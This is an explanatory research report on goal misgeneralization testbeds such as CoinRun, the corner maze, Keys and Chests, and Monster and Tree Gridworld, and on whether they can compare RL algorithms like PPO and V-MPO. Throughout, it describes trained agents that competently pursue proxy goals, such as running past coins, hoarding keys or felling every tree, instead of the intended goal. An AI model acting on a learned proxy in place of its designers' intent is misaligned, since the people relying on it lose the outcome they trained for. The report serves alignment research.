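# Goal misgeneralization testbeds as instruments for comparing learning algorithms

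## What is a goal misgeneralization testbed, and why use one to compare learning algorithms?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

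These CoinRun levels form a testbed, which is an environment with a training version and a test version. In the training version, the intended goal (collect the coin) and a proxy goal (reach the right-hand end) earn the same reward. In the test version, the two goals conflict. Researchers built the first testbeds to demonstrate that goal misgeneralization happens. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this failure with specification gaming, where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun the reward is correct, since only the coin earns points, but the agent still learns to do something else. The same environments might also show whether different learning algorithms, given the same reward, acquire different goals.

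### Basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run through the game (an episode), with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a coin that the agent reaches after 100 steps adds about 9 points to the return instead of 10.

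An agent's policy gives a probability for each available action in each state. A value function predicts the agent's expected return from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute both, and training adjusts their weights to increase the expected return. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic), and use the critic's predictions to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Two actor-critic methods appear repeatedly in the testbed studies. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much a single update can change the policy. V-MPO trains the actor to imitate its own better-than-expected actions, with more weight on the better ones.

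A program generates CoinRun's levels, so training and testing each draw on a distribution of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes precisely how the two distributions differ. It treats a goal as a reward function and calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns less than the best possible return under the intended goal. A level with the coin at the far end is non-distinguishing, because an agent that runs to the end also gets the coin. Goal misgeneralization is a risk when training consists almost entirely of non-distinguishing levels and the test consists mostly of distinguishing ones.

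The last term, inductive bias, is a learner's tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when many different settings of a network's weights can earn the same return on the training levels. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. If the target is a red cross, the reward alone does not determine whether the agent should follow colour or shape. The agents' choices tended to follow shape more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the agents' convolutional networks, a type of image-processing network in which earlier work had found the same tendency.

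### Two definitions, and why the difference matters for a comparison

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a policy acting in a goal-directed way in the test environment but earning low reward there. Under their formal test, a policy is goal-directed if the pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule for reacting to observations does. An observer infers this goal from the agent's behaviour.

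Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also define goals by behaviour, without requiring the system to represent a goal internally. Their definition extends to systems trained without reinforcement learning, and it requires the system to have, in the test setting, the capabilities that the intended goal demands. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well with little further training compared with learning the task from scratch. If the system lacks the capabilities needed for the intended goal, they call the failure a failure of capability generalization.

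The two definitions will usually agree for a single demonstration with a skilled agent, but they can disagree when the learners being compared differ in skill. Suppose learner A produces an agent that collects the coin wherever it lies. Learner B produces an agent that also heads for the coin but has never mastered the jump onto high ledges, so it runs on to the end of the level whenever the coin lies on one. B's agent earns low reward on those levels while behaving in an orderly, purposeful way, so it could count as goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues. A researcher might then conclude that A and B instil different goals. The capability condition rules out that conclusion because B's agent lacks the skill to reach those coins.

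Unequal skill between agents is a realistic worry. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), a study outside the testbed literature, trained agents with several algorithms in models that combine the economy and the climate. Different algorithms converged to significantly different policies, but the actor-critic method A2C struggled to learn with the same training budget as the others, even after substantial tuning. Such differences in behaviour may reflect only incomplete learning.

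The definition of Langosco and colleagues also sets no threshold for a "low" return. This matters little when an agent misses most coins, but it becomes a problem when one learner averages 6 points and another 4. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) discuss this problem more generally in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They argue that a shortfall from the best possible return cannot separate a harmless result from a harmful one, and they propose comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Their concern is catastrophe in powerful systems, but comparisons of learners in small games also need a reference point, preferably one fixed before the results come in.

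### From demonstration to measuring instrument

If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, the training reward does not favor either. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and behave differently on the test data. They say that which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects, such as the initial weights. A researcher can therefore measure a difference in inductive bias by changing only the learner, keeping the game, the reward and the training levels the same, and observing which goal the agent pursues in the test version. The agent need not change between training and test. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), formally describes a misgeneralizing agent as one that acts as a maximizer of the proxy reward in both. Its behavior matches that of a maximizer of the true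 reward only in training.

The goal an agent learns can depend on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that changing only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, can be enough to change an agent's preference. The quantity to compare is therefore the probability, over many seeds, that a learner acquires the proxy goal. If two learners each acquire the proxy in exactly half of their runs, their biases are identical on this measure, but a researcher who trains one agent with each will see them pursue different goals half the time.

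The reasoning also works best when the two goals match exactly in training. If training includes a few distinguishing levels, the proxy earns slightly less than the intended goal, and a learner that optimizes more thoroughly may abandon the proxy for that reason alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, where returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, at least one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy in deployment and does worse on the intended goal. This shows that the outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on inductive bias, which they expressly leave out of their model, so its likelihood has to be studied by experiment.

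The idea of such an experiment is older than the testbeds. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, and then testing it where they differ. He also suggested changing the model's inductive biases or capacity to see whether it learns different proxies. He thought the agent might need an explicit optimization procedure built into its network, but the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues showed goal misgeneralization without one, using an ordinary convolutional network. The suggestion to vary inductive biases or capacity has received much less attention than the basic experiment.

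Langosco and colleagues give a reason to compare learning algorithms. They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not in the test. In their view, almost every real-world problem requires varied training, and proxies are common in complex environments. They conclude that the failure "depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm" push the agent toward the proxy. They reach this conclusion by elimination, and their experiments do not test it. They trained every agent in their arcade games with PPO and the same type of network, and varied the training levels, for instance by changing the share of levels with a randomly placed coin.

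Langosco and colleagues conjecture that the bias favours proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that yield reward more often along the way. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post, gives a geometric argument for why simpler goals might be favoured. It argues that a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's weights, so the solutions that implement it fill more of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to reach one. The post reports no experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than the size of the region. Brown and Young have since found some support for this view. Preferences that their agents acquired in a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. None of this shows whether the favoured goal would change under another learning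 algorithm.

Knowing which goal an algorithm tends to learn would help little if ordinary training nearly always produced some wrong goal, as it may on complex tasks, which contain many possible proxies. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect inductive biases to make one candidate goal much more likely than the others, and suggest that understanding those biases better could let researchers predict misgeneralization, and perhaps alter the biases to favour the intended goal. Comparing algorithms in a small game is a modest test of this hope, because if changing the algorithm never changed the goal, there would be little reason to look for a remedy in the choice of algorithm.

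### What "the algorithm" covers

Researchers use "the algorithm" loosely for three parts of a training set-up, each of which could affect the goal the agent learns. The update rule, such as PPO or V-MPO, is the formula that turns a batch of experience into a change in the network's weights. The network computes actions from what is on the screen, and may have a memory of earlier frames. The training data depend on which levels the agent plays, how many, and in what order.

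Researchers often change one of these parts but give the change a name that suggests another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared "training methods" that all used PPO and the same network design but selected levels differently, so their results are about training data. Brown and Young also used PPO with one network and varied the sequence of goals in training. They list other algorithms as future work, in particular DQN, which learns a value for each action and has no separate actor. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they used the V-MPO algorithm, a network with memory, and far more training levels, so a difference between their agents and the original ones could come from any of these changes.

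This report treats the update rule, the network and the training data separately. "Learning algorithm" means the update rule together with the choice of training data, and "learner" means the whole system, including the network, the optimizer and the settings.

Even so, no experiment can separate the parts completely, because a reinforcement learning agent produces much of its own data. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, PPO made three passes over each batch of new experience before collecting the next. DQN normally stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. A researcher who replaces PPO with DQN can keep the levels the same, but the two agents will behave differently on them from early in training and so learn from different experience.

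## What can each environment reveal about the goal an agent has learned?

The original testbeds are five games. Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun, a maze and Keys and Chests by modifying games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels that the agent sees as pixels. Shah and colleagues made two gridworlds, Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld, in which the agent moves between squares on a small board and sees the whole board. A game is useful for comparing two algorithms if pursuing the proxy goal in training earns as much reward as pursuing the intended goal, and if an observer can tell during the test whether the agent has a wrong goal or lacks a skill. The five games differ a good deal in how well they meet each condition.

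### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the shift moves the coin from the right-hand end of the level to a random reachable place. Touching the coin ends the episode. Shah and colleagues later made the size of this shift adjustable. They draw the coin's horizontal position from between x% and 100% of the level's length, in steps of 10%, and let the coin fall from there onto something solid. At x = 100 the coin is always at the end, and lower values spread it over more of the level. By setting x separately for training and testing, a researcher can test how much variety in the coin's position each algorithm needs before its agents follow the coin.

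An agent that runs past the coin could be following any of several proxies, such as "move right", "reach the end of the level" or, as Langosco and colleagues point out, "go to a tall wall that faces left". These all lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary test level, so two algorithms could learn different proxies and earn identical scores. Langosco and colleagues had to alter the wall at the end of the level to distinguish moving right from heading for the wall.

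The layout also makes the score harder to interpret. Levels run from left to right, so an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. An agent that misses the coin plays on until time runs out and scores zero, as Shah and colleagues explain beside their videos of the game. An agent that an enemy kills halfway also scores zero. An average of 4 points might therefore come from a skilled agent that collects some coins by accident, or from a clumsy one that heads for every coin but usually dies on the way.

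### The maze with the cheese in the corner

The maze offers a cleaner choice. Procgen draws each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects the squares without forming loops, so only one direct route leads from the agent to any given place. The agent, drawn as a mouse, earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (Another version of the maze sets colour against shape, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner version as a gridworld in 2025.)

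Each place in the maze has only one direct route to it, so the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same up to some square, where they split. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) call this the decision square in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. There the agent chooses between the two goals, and both choices require much the same skill at following corridors. A researcher can also exclude mazes in which the cheese lies on the way to the corner, which avoids most of the accidental successes that are a problem in CoinRun.

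Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. At size 1, the cheese is always in the corner. As the region grows, the corner becomes a less reliable guide to the cheese's location. Agents trained with larger regions performed better on fully random mazes, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

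This series of sizes is probably the maze's most useful feature for comparing algorithms. A test at size 1 alone would reveal little if every algorithm's agents always went to the corner. With the whole series, a researcher can find the size at which each algorithm's agents begin to follow the cheese in most test mazes. If one algorithm switches at size 4 and another at size 12, they differ, but the reason is less clear. Above size 1, agents that follow the corner proxy miss some reward in training, so an early switch may reflect more thorough optimization instead of a different inductive bias.

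"Going to the corner" also oversimplifies what these agents learn. Mini and colleagues re-examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went to the corner, and in some it went to neither.

Mini and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns features of a maze into a probability, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. They used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The formula predicted correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance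 from the decision square mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks close on the screen, even if the path to it is long. These findings mostly held for more than a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions.

A comparison of algorithms therefore needs more than one percentage. Suppose two algorithms produce agents that reach the cheese in 70% of mazes. One agent might always go for cheese within a certain distance and never for cheese beyond it, while the other might go for the cheese 70% of the time at any distance. The average does not show this difference, and it would also change if the researcher used larger test mazes. Plotting each agent's choices against distance would show the difference.

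Researchers can also use the maze to test whether an agent that goes to the corner detects the cheese at all. The five-by-five network has an intermediate layer with 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels track the position of the cheese, and they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with only 11% when it was in the same place. The network evidently detects the cheese, so a failure to detect it is a poor explanation for its trips to the corner.

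The same may not hold at size 1, where the cheese never moves during training, so the network doesn't need to detect it. Agents trained with one algorithm might fail to detect the cheese and agents trained with another might detect it and walk past, but both would end up in the same corner.

### Keys and Chests

The proxy in Keys and Chests is a means to the reward, rather than a place or a direction as in CoinRun and the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, in which the player must collect coloured keys to reach a gem behind matching locks, according to the Procgen documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*. In the adapted maze, the agent picks up a key by walking onto it. Walking onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys.

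The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels have twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A goal of collecting every key and then opening the chests would also fit much of this behaviour.

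Collecting keys is an instrumental goal, because a key gives no reward itself but is needed to open a chest. The training levels make keys look valuable because they have more chests than keys. Suppose a training level starts with 5 keys and 10 chests. Each opened chest uses up one key, so there are always 5 more unopened chests than usable keys. The agent can turn every key it finds into a reward, and with so many chests it can usually do so soon. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, only half the keys can lead to a reward.

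The proxy is also denser than the reward, so an agent pursuing it succeeds more often. The agent has to find a key and then a chest to earn a reward, but it needs only the key to satisfy the proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason the agent may have learned the proxy.

Algorithms could differ here in how they assign credit for a reward to earlier actions. PPO, as Langosco and colleagues ran it, credits an action with the critic's prediction errors that follow it. These errors come from rewards, or changes in the critic's estimate of future reward, that the critic had not predicted. An error k steps later has weight (γλ)^k, where γ is the discount factor and λ controls how far back credit reaches. With their values of γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the weight falls to about 0.35 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 50.

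If the nearest chest is 50 steps away, very little of its reward is credited directly to picking up the key, so the actor learns the value of keys mainly through the critic. Once the critic predicts a higher return when the agent holds a key, picking one up counts as better than expected, and training reinforces the pick-up before the agent opens any chest. An algorithm that credits each action with the full return to the end of the episode would depend less on the critic. It might tie the value of a key more closely to the number of chests left, although keys would still lead to rewards throughout training. This is a conjecture, because the only runs available used PPO.

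Exploration could matter too. Collecting keys is an imperfect proxy even in training, since an agent that gathered keys but never opened a chest would earn nothing. An algorithm that explores little might settle early into collecting keys and opening whatever chests are on the way. One that explores more is more likely to discover that a detour to the nearest chest after each key brings the reward sooner. Even with more exploration, the agent would never encounter a surplus key, because the training levels contain none.

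The return is a poor measure of such differences. With γ = 0.999, a 50-step detour to collect useless keys lowers the discounted value of the last chest by only about 5%. Yet Langosco and colleagues' learning curves show a much lower return in testing than in training, so delay alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The episodes that the agent wasted on its own inventory may explain part of the gap, but they look more like confusion than pursuit of a goal.

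The order in which an agent picks things up is better evidence of its goal. The game's inventor suggested writing two reference agents by hand, one that plays as well as possible for keys and one that does the same for chests, and checking which the trained agent resembles. This would also help when two algorithms differ in skill, because an agent that only wanders would resemble neither.

### Monster Gridworld

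In Monster Gridworld, the shift comes from letting the agent play for longer. The 14-by-14 board starts with the agent, five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield when a monster catches it, the monster and the shield both disappear and the reward is 0. Picking up a shield earns nothing, and the agent can hold at most ten.

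The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues used V-MPO to train agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten seeds per length and at least 3 billion steps per agent, and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Some monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in 25-step training episodes. Later in the test episodes, the agents have often destroyed every monster, so more shields are useless.

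Agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields and ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on 200. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random, which suggests they were only walking over them by chance.

But the 25-step agents did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals from "prefer shields only when monsters are present" to "prefer shields always", and place these agents in the middle. A graded result like this helps when comparing algorithms, because one algorithm's agents might be further along the spectrum than another's even if neither group is at an end. The agent that moves at random is a useful baseline.

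Differences in skill are harder to remove, because in this game an agent's skill affects what it can learn about its goal. Suppose one algorithm's agents learn to destroy all the monsters within 20 steps. In the last five steps of every training episode, apples then still earn them points but shields are useless. A second algorithm's less skilful agents never reach that situation. The first algorithm might produce agents with the intended goal for this reason alone, even if both algorithms have the same inductive bias.

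An agent's skill also affects how much the test can reveal. An agent that needs 150 steps to clear the board of monsters has only 50 left to show what it prefers. Researchers could avoid this by starting some test episodes without monsters, but the agents' training experience would still differ.

Shah and colleagues also discarded the best and worst seed for each training length and averaged the other eight. This gives a steadier estimate of typical behaviour, but counting how often agents learn each goal would require the discarded runs too.

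The designers recall that they knew from the start which mechanism they wanted to show, and that they changed the game quite a bit before the results were reasonably clean. In one early version, the agents ran around to avoid the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the designers made the monsters faster. In the final game, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. In another version, the agents seemed to move almost at random instead of planning a path, possibly because apples and shields were so close together that planning brought little benefit.

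The designers changed the game until agents trained with V-MPO misgeneralized. This is fine for a demonstration, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples reveal little about how likely the failure is, because they designed them to display it. But the adjustments bias a comparison between algorithms. If agents trained with a second algorithm collect fewer useless shields, this may only mean that nobody has adjusted the game to make that algorithm fail. For a fair comparison, the researcher would need to fix the rules before seeing how either algorithm behaves, or make the same effort to produce the failure in both.

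### Tree Gridworld

Tree Gridworld has no separate training and test versions. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 board that starts with 10 trees, and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. There are no episodes or resets. The agent learns as it plays, so Shah and colleagues treat everything it has experienced so far as its training data. The situation changes only because of what the agent does to the trees.

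New trees grow faster when more trees are standing. If there are n trees and n is below 10, the probability that a new one appears on a random empty square in the next step is

r = max(r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

with r_min = 10⁻⁶, r_max = 0.3 and n_max = 10. For five trees, log 6 / log 11 is about 0.747, and 0.3 times this is 0.224. The average wait for a new tree is 1/r steps.

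| Trees standing | Probability of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |

Tree growth slows by only about a fifth when the number of trees falls from nine to five, but it nearly stops when the last tree is gone. If the agent leaves a single remaining tree alone, the board refills in about 49 steps on average, whereas an empty board takes a million steps to grow its first tree. The intended goal is therefore to chop sustainably, slowing down when trees are scarce, while the proxy is to chop as fast as possible.

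To follow what the agent had learned at each point in training, Shah and colleagues measured its "affinity" for trees. They paused the learning, placed n trees at random, and ran the current policy for 200 steps in a special version of the game where every chopped tree is replaced at once by a new one. Affinity compares the policy's return with that of a random policy and that of a greedy policy that always goes for trees:

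affinity = (policy's return − random return) / (greedy return − random return)

If the random policy chops 10 trees in 200 steps, the greedy one 60 and the agent 35, the affinity is (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.5. A value near 0 means that the agent chops about as many trees as the random policy, and a value near 1 means that it chops about as many as the greedy one. Shah and colleagues repeated the measurement 100 times for each number of trees from 1 to 10. They note that the measurement is imperfect because the nearest trees tend to disappear first during real play, so the remaining ones are usually further away than in the measurement.

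They describe one run, picked at random, in four phases, and report that runs with other seeds showed the same pattern:

- **Phase A:** The agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so the board usually has 10 trees.
- **Phase B:** The agent has learned to chop and its reward has risen, but it goes on chopping even when only one to three trees are left. Most boards lose all their trees, and a long period with almost no reward follows.
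- **Phase C:** The agent's affinity has dropped to nearly zero when one to three trees remain. Trees and reward recover.
- **Phase D:** The agent mostly leaves the trees alone when there are six or fewer, and its affinity rises sharply at seven. The boards usually have six to nine trees.

The agent could recover because Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the board at once. Even with every board empty, a tree would appear on one of them about every 3,900 steps. When they set r_min to zero, so that an empty board stayed empty, the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

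Phase B may not show a wrong goal at all, since the agent corrected itself once it had experienced scarcity. Shah and colleagues reply, in effect, that everything the agent had experienced up to its first peak in reward favoured chopping better, so "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fitted that experience equally well. They also list chopping at a given speed among the agent's capabilities, and an agent that can chop quickly should not find it hard to chop less. Their description is defensible, but a fault that disappears with more experience is hard to distinguish from unfinished learning, which complicates any comparison between algorithms.

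With r_min above zero, an algorithm that masters the game should end up somewhere like phase D. Algorithms could then differ only in how badly the trees collapse and how long the collapse lasts, and both depend on learning speed. A fast learner might clear the boards before it experiences scarcity, while a slow learner might thin the trees gradually, earn less as they dwindle, and adjust before they are gone. The slower algorithm would then appear to have instilled a better goal, when it had only taken longer to learn to chop. Setting r_min to zero would at least let researchers count how many boards end up permanently empty, but learning speed would still influence the count.

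DQN's reuse of stored experience could also affect behavior in ways that might be mistaken for a difference in goals. Early in the collapse, most of the stored experience would come from the time when trees were plentiful and chopping was always rewarded, so learning from it again could make the agent keep chopping for longer. Reuse could also speed up the recovery, because the stored experience would include the moments when the last trees disappeared, while an algorithm limited to new experience has almost nothing to learn from on an empty board.

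Even the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. An agent beside the last tree could chop it now for 1 point, or leave it standing and chop each new tree that appears. Ignoring walking time, the second plan earns about 0.087 points per step. With γ = 0.999, the discounted total is about 87 points, so the agent should spare the tree. With γ = 0.9, the total is about 0.87 points, so the agent should chop it. If two algorithms used these discount factors, one agent might destroy the trees and the other preserve them, even though each did what was best under its own training objective.

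The designers report that they originally wanted a never-ending version of Monster Gridworld, but could not find a reinforcement learning algorithm that worked on it. The agents typically failed even to learn to collect shields. After trying for quite a while to fix this, the designers removed the shields and kept the trees, and with some tuning the agent began to learn. Learning without resets seems to have been difficult enough that an algorithm new to the game might also fail, in which case we would learn nothing about its goals.

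Shah and colleagues did not release code for Tree Gridworld, so anyone who wants to try another algorithm has to rebuild it. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (Andrews, 2024) describes one attempt, a game called Treechop, which Andrews submitted as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. Treechop keeps the 10-by-10 board and the regrowing trees but draws them in the pixel style of the Procgen games, so that it works with the PPO training code of Langosco and colleagues. It also has options for a larger board and for chopped trees to leave stumps for a few steps.

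Andrews trained a PPO agent in Treechop and recorded it learning to chop trees at around 100,000 steps, after roughly an hour on a CPU. The project did not reproduce the collapse and recovery, and Andrews left the code for counting trees and measuring affinity as future work, along with a planned 30-hour training run on a GPU. Treechop therefore provides a PPO version of the game but no evidence yet about the goal that PPO learns in it. If a longer run came out differently from the original, the cause would be hard to identify, because Treechop changes the learning algorithm, the network and what the agent sees all at once.

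## Did PPO and V-MPO learn the same proxy in CoinRun?

Shah and colleagues used V-MPO for all their game agents, but they name the algorithm only in an appendix. Someone who reads only the main text could easily assume that they used PPO, as Langosco and colleagues did.

| Testbed | Study | Update rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, both mazes, Keys and Chests | Langosco and colleagues | PPO | Residual network without memory |
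| CoinRun | Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | Wide residual network with memory |
| Monster Gridworld, Tree Gridworld | Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | Small convolutional network in place of the residual one |
| CoinRun | *CoinRun* (2023) | Not named | Not named |
| New versions of the corner maze and Keys and Chests | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO | One design for all training methods |
| Maze with coloured shapes | Brown and Young | PPO | Convolutional network |

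CoinRun is the only game here with evidence about the goals of both PPO and V-MPO agents, because Andrews's PPO version of Tree Gridworld has not yet produced evidence about its agent's goal.

### The two update rules

PPO and V-MPO both begin by running the policy and using the critic to help estimate each action's advantage, which is how much higher the return was after that action than the critic had predicted. They differ in how they use the advantages to change the policy.

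Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO so that an agent could learn from the same batch of experience several times. Earlier policy-gradient methods often changed the policy destructively when researchers tried this. For each action, PPO computes a ratio ρ, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then adjusts the network to increase the average of

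min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Langosco and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.20 in some state, and the jump had an advantage of +2. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.24, and raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage was −2, lowering the probability stops paying at 0.16. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update makes a bad action more likely, the penalty keeps growing.

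Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't forbid one. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit on the change. The full objective also trains the critic to predict returns, and it can include a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, which Langosco and colleagues used.

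V-MPO treats the policy update as a kind of imitation. Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. A frozen copy of the policy plays and collects a batch of experience.
2. The critic's predictions give an advantage for every action in the batch.
3. The algorithm keeps the half of the actions with the highest advantages.
4. Each kept action i receives a weight wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/η), where η is a positive number called the temperature and the sum runs over the kept actions.
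5. The algorithm makes the kept actions more probable by minimizing −Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aᵢ in state sᵢ.
6. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the frozen one, across all the states in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains four actions with advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2. V-MPO drops the last two. With a temperature η of 1, the first action gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. With η = 0.5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so a lower temperature concentrates learning on the best actions. PPO would use all four actions and push down the probabilities of the two with negative advantages. V-MPO doesn't push any probabilities down directly, although making one action more likely in a state makes the others there less likely.

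V-MPO also ranks actions across the whole batch. If most actions in a batch turn out worse than predicted, the better half will include some with negative advantages, and the agent will imitate those too.

V-MPO adjusts the temperature η automatically, subject to a limit on how unequal the weights may become. In their Atari experiments, Song and colleagues set this limit to a KL divergence of 0.02, where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. At this limit, η settles at roughly five times the standard deviation of the kept advantages, so an action one standard deviation better than another gets only about 22% more weight. Shah and colleagues used the Atari settings for CoinRun with a few listed changes, so their agents probably gave fairly equal weight to each action in the better half when imitating them.

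PPO and V-MPO might respond differently once a few training levels have the coin away from the end wall. An agent that runs past such a coin earns less than its critic predicted. PPO can use this shortfall to make the actions involved less likely. V-MPO discards the worse half of the batch, including many of those actions, so its actor would learn mainly from episodes in which it happened to hit the coin. V-MPO might need more of these levels before its agent starts to follow the coin. Neither CoinRun study tests this conjecture.

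PPO and V-MPO are still similar algorithms. Both are on-policy, so they learn from experience that the current policy, or a recent copy of it, has just produced. Both are also actor-critic methods, and in the CoinRun studies the actor and critic shared most of their network. The pair covers little of the range of algorithms, leaving out DQN; model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment and plan with those predictions; and evolutionary methods, which vary the weights at random and keep the versions that score well. Even MPO, from which Song and colleagues developed V-MPO, differs from both in that it learns from stored experience and estimates a value for each action.

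### What the agents did

Langosco and colleagues trained their PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran past the coin in the test. To find out why, the researchers made it possible for the agent to pass through the end wall. It did so in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which suggests that its proxy was "move right" rather than "go to the wall". However, the critic assigned its highest value to the position beside the wall.

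They also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in different shares of the training levels, then counted how often each agent missed the coin and reached the end in the test levels. This happened much less often when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues trained V-MPO agents with ten seeds. They kept the checkpoint with the highest mean training reward from each run and tested it in 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran to the end in the test and typically ignored a coin in the middle. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected it wherever it was in the test.

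The 2% for PPO is a share of levels, while the 20% for V-MPO is a share of each level's length, so it doesn't follow that PPO needs only a tenth as much variety as V-MPO. In the PPO experiment, about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels had a randomly placed coin, which could be anywhere the agent could reach. In the V-MPO experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in 10% steps, so in the 20% condition it was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, with equal probability. The coin was therefore short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels.

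Following the proxy also loses different amounts of reward in the two conditions. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin misses half of the coins that are not at the end of the level. It would lose about 1% of the available reward when 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, and about a third when the coin's position varies over the last 20% of every level. The V-MPO agents therefore had a much stronger incentive to abandon the proxy, so their success is weak evidence of how they would respond to rare exceptions.

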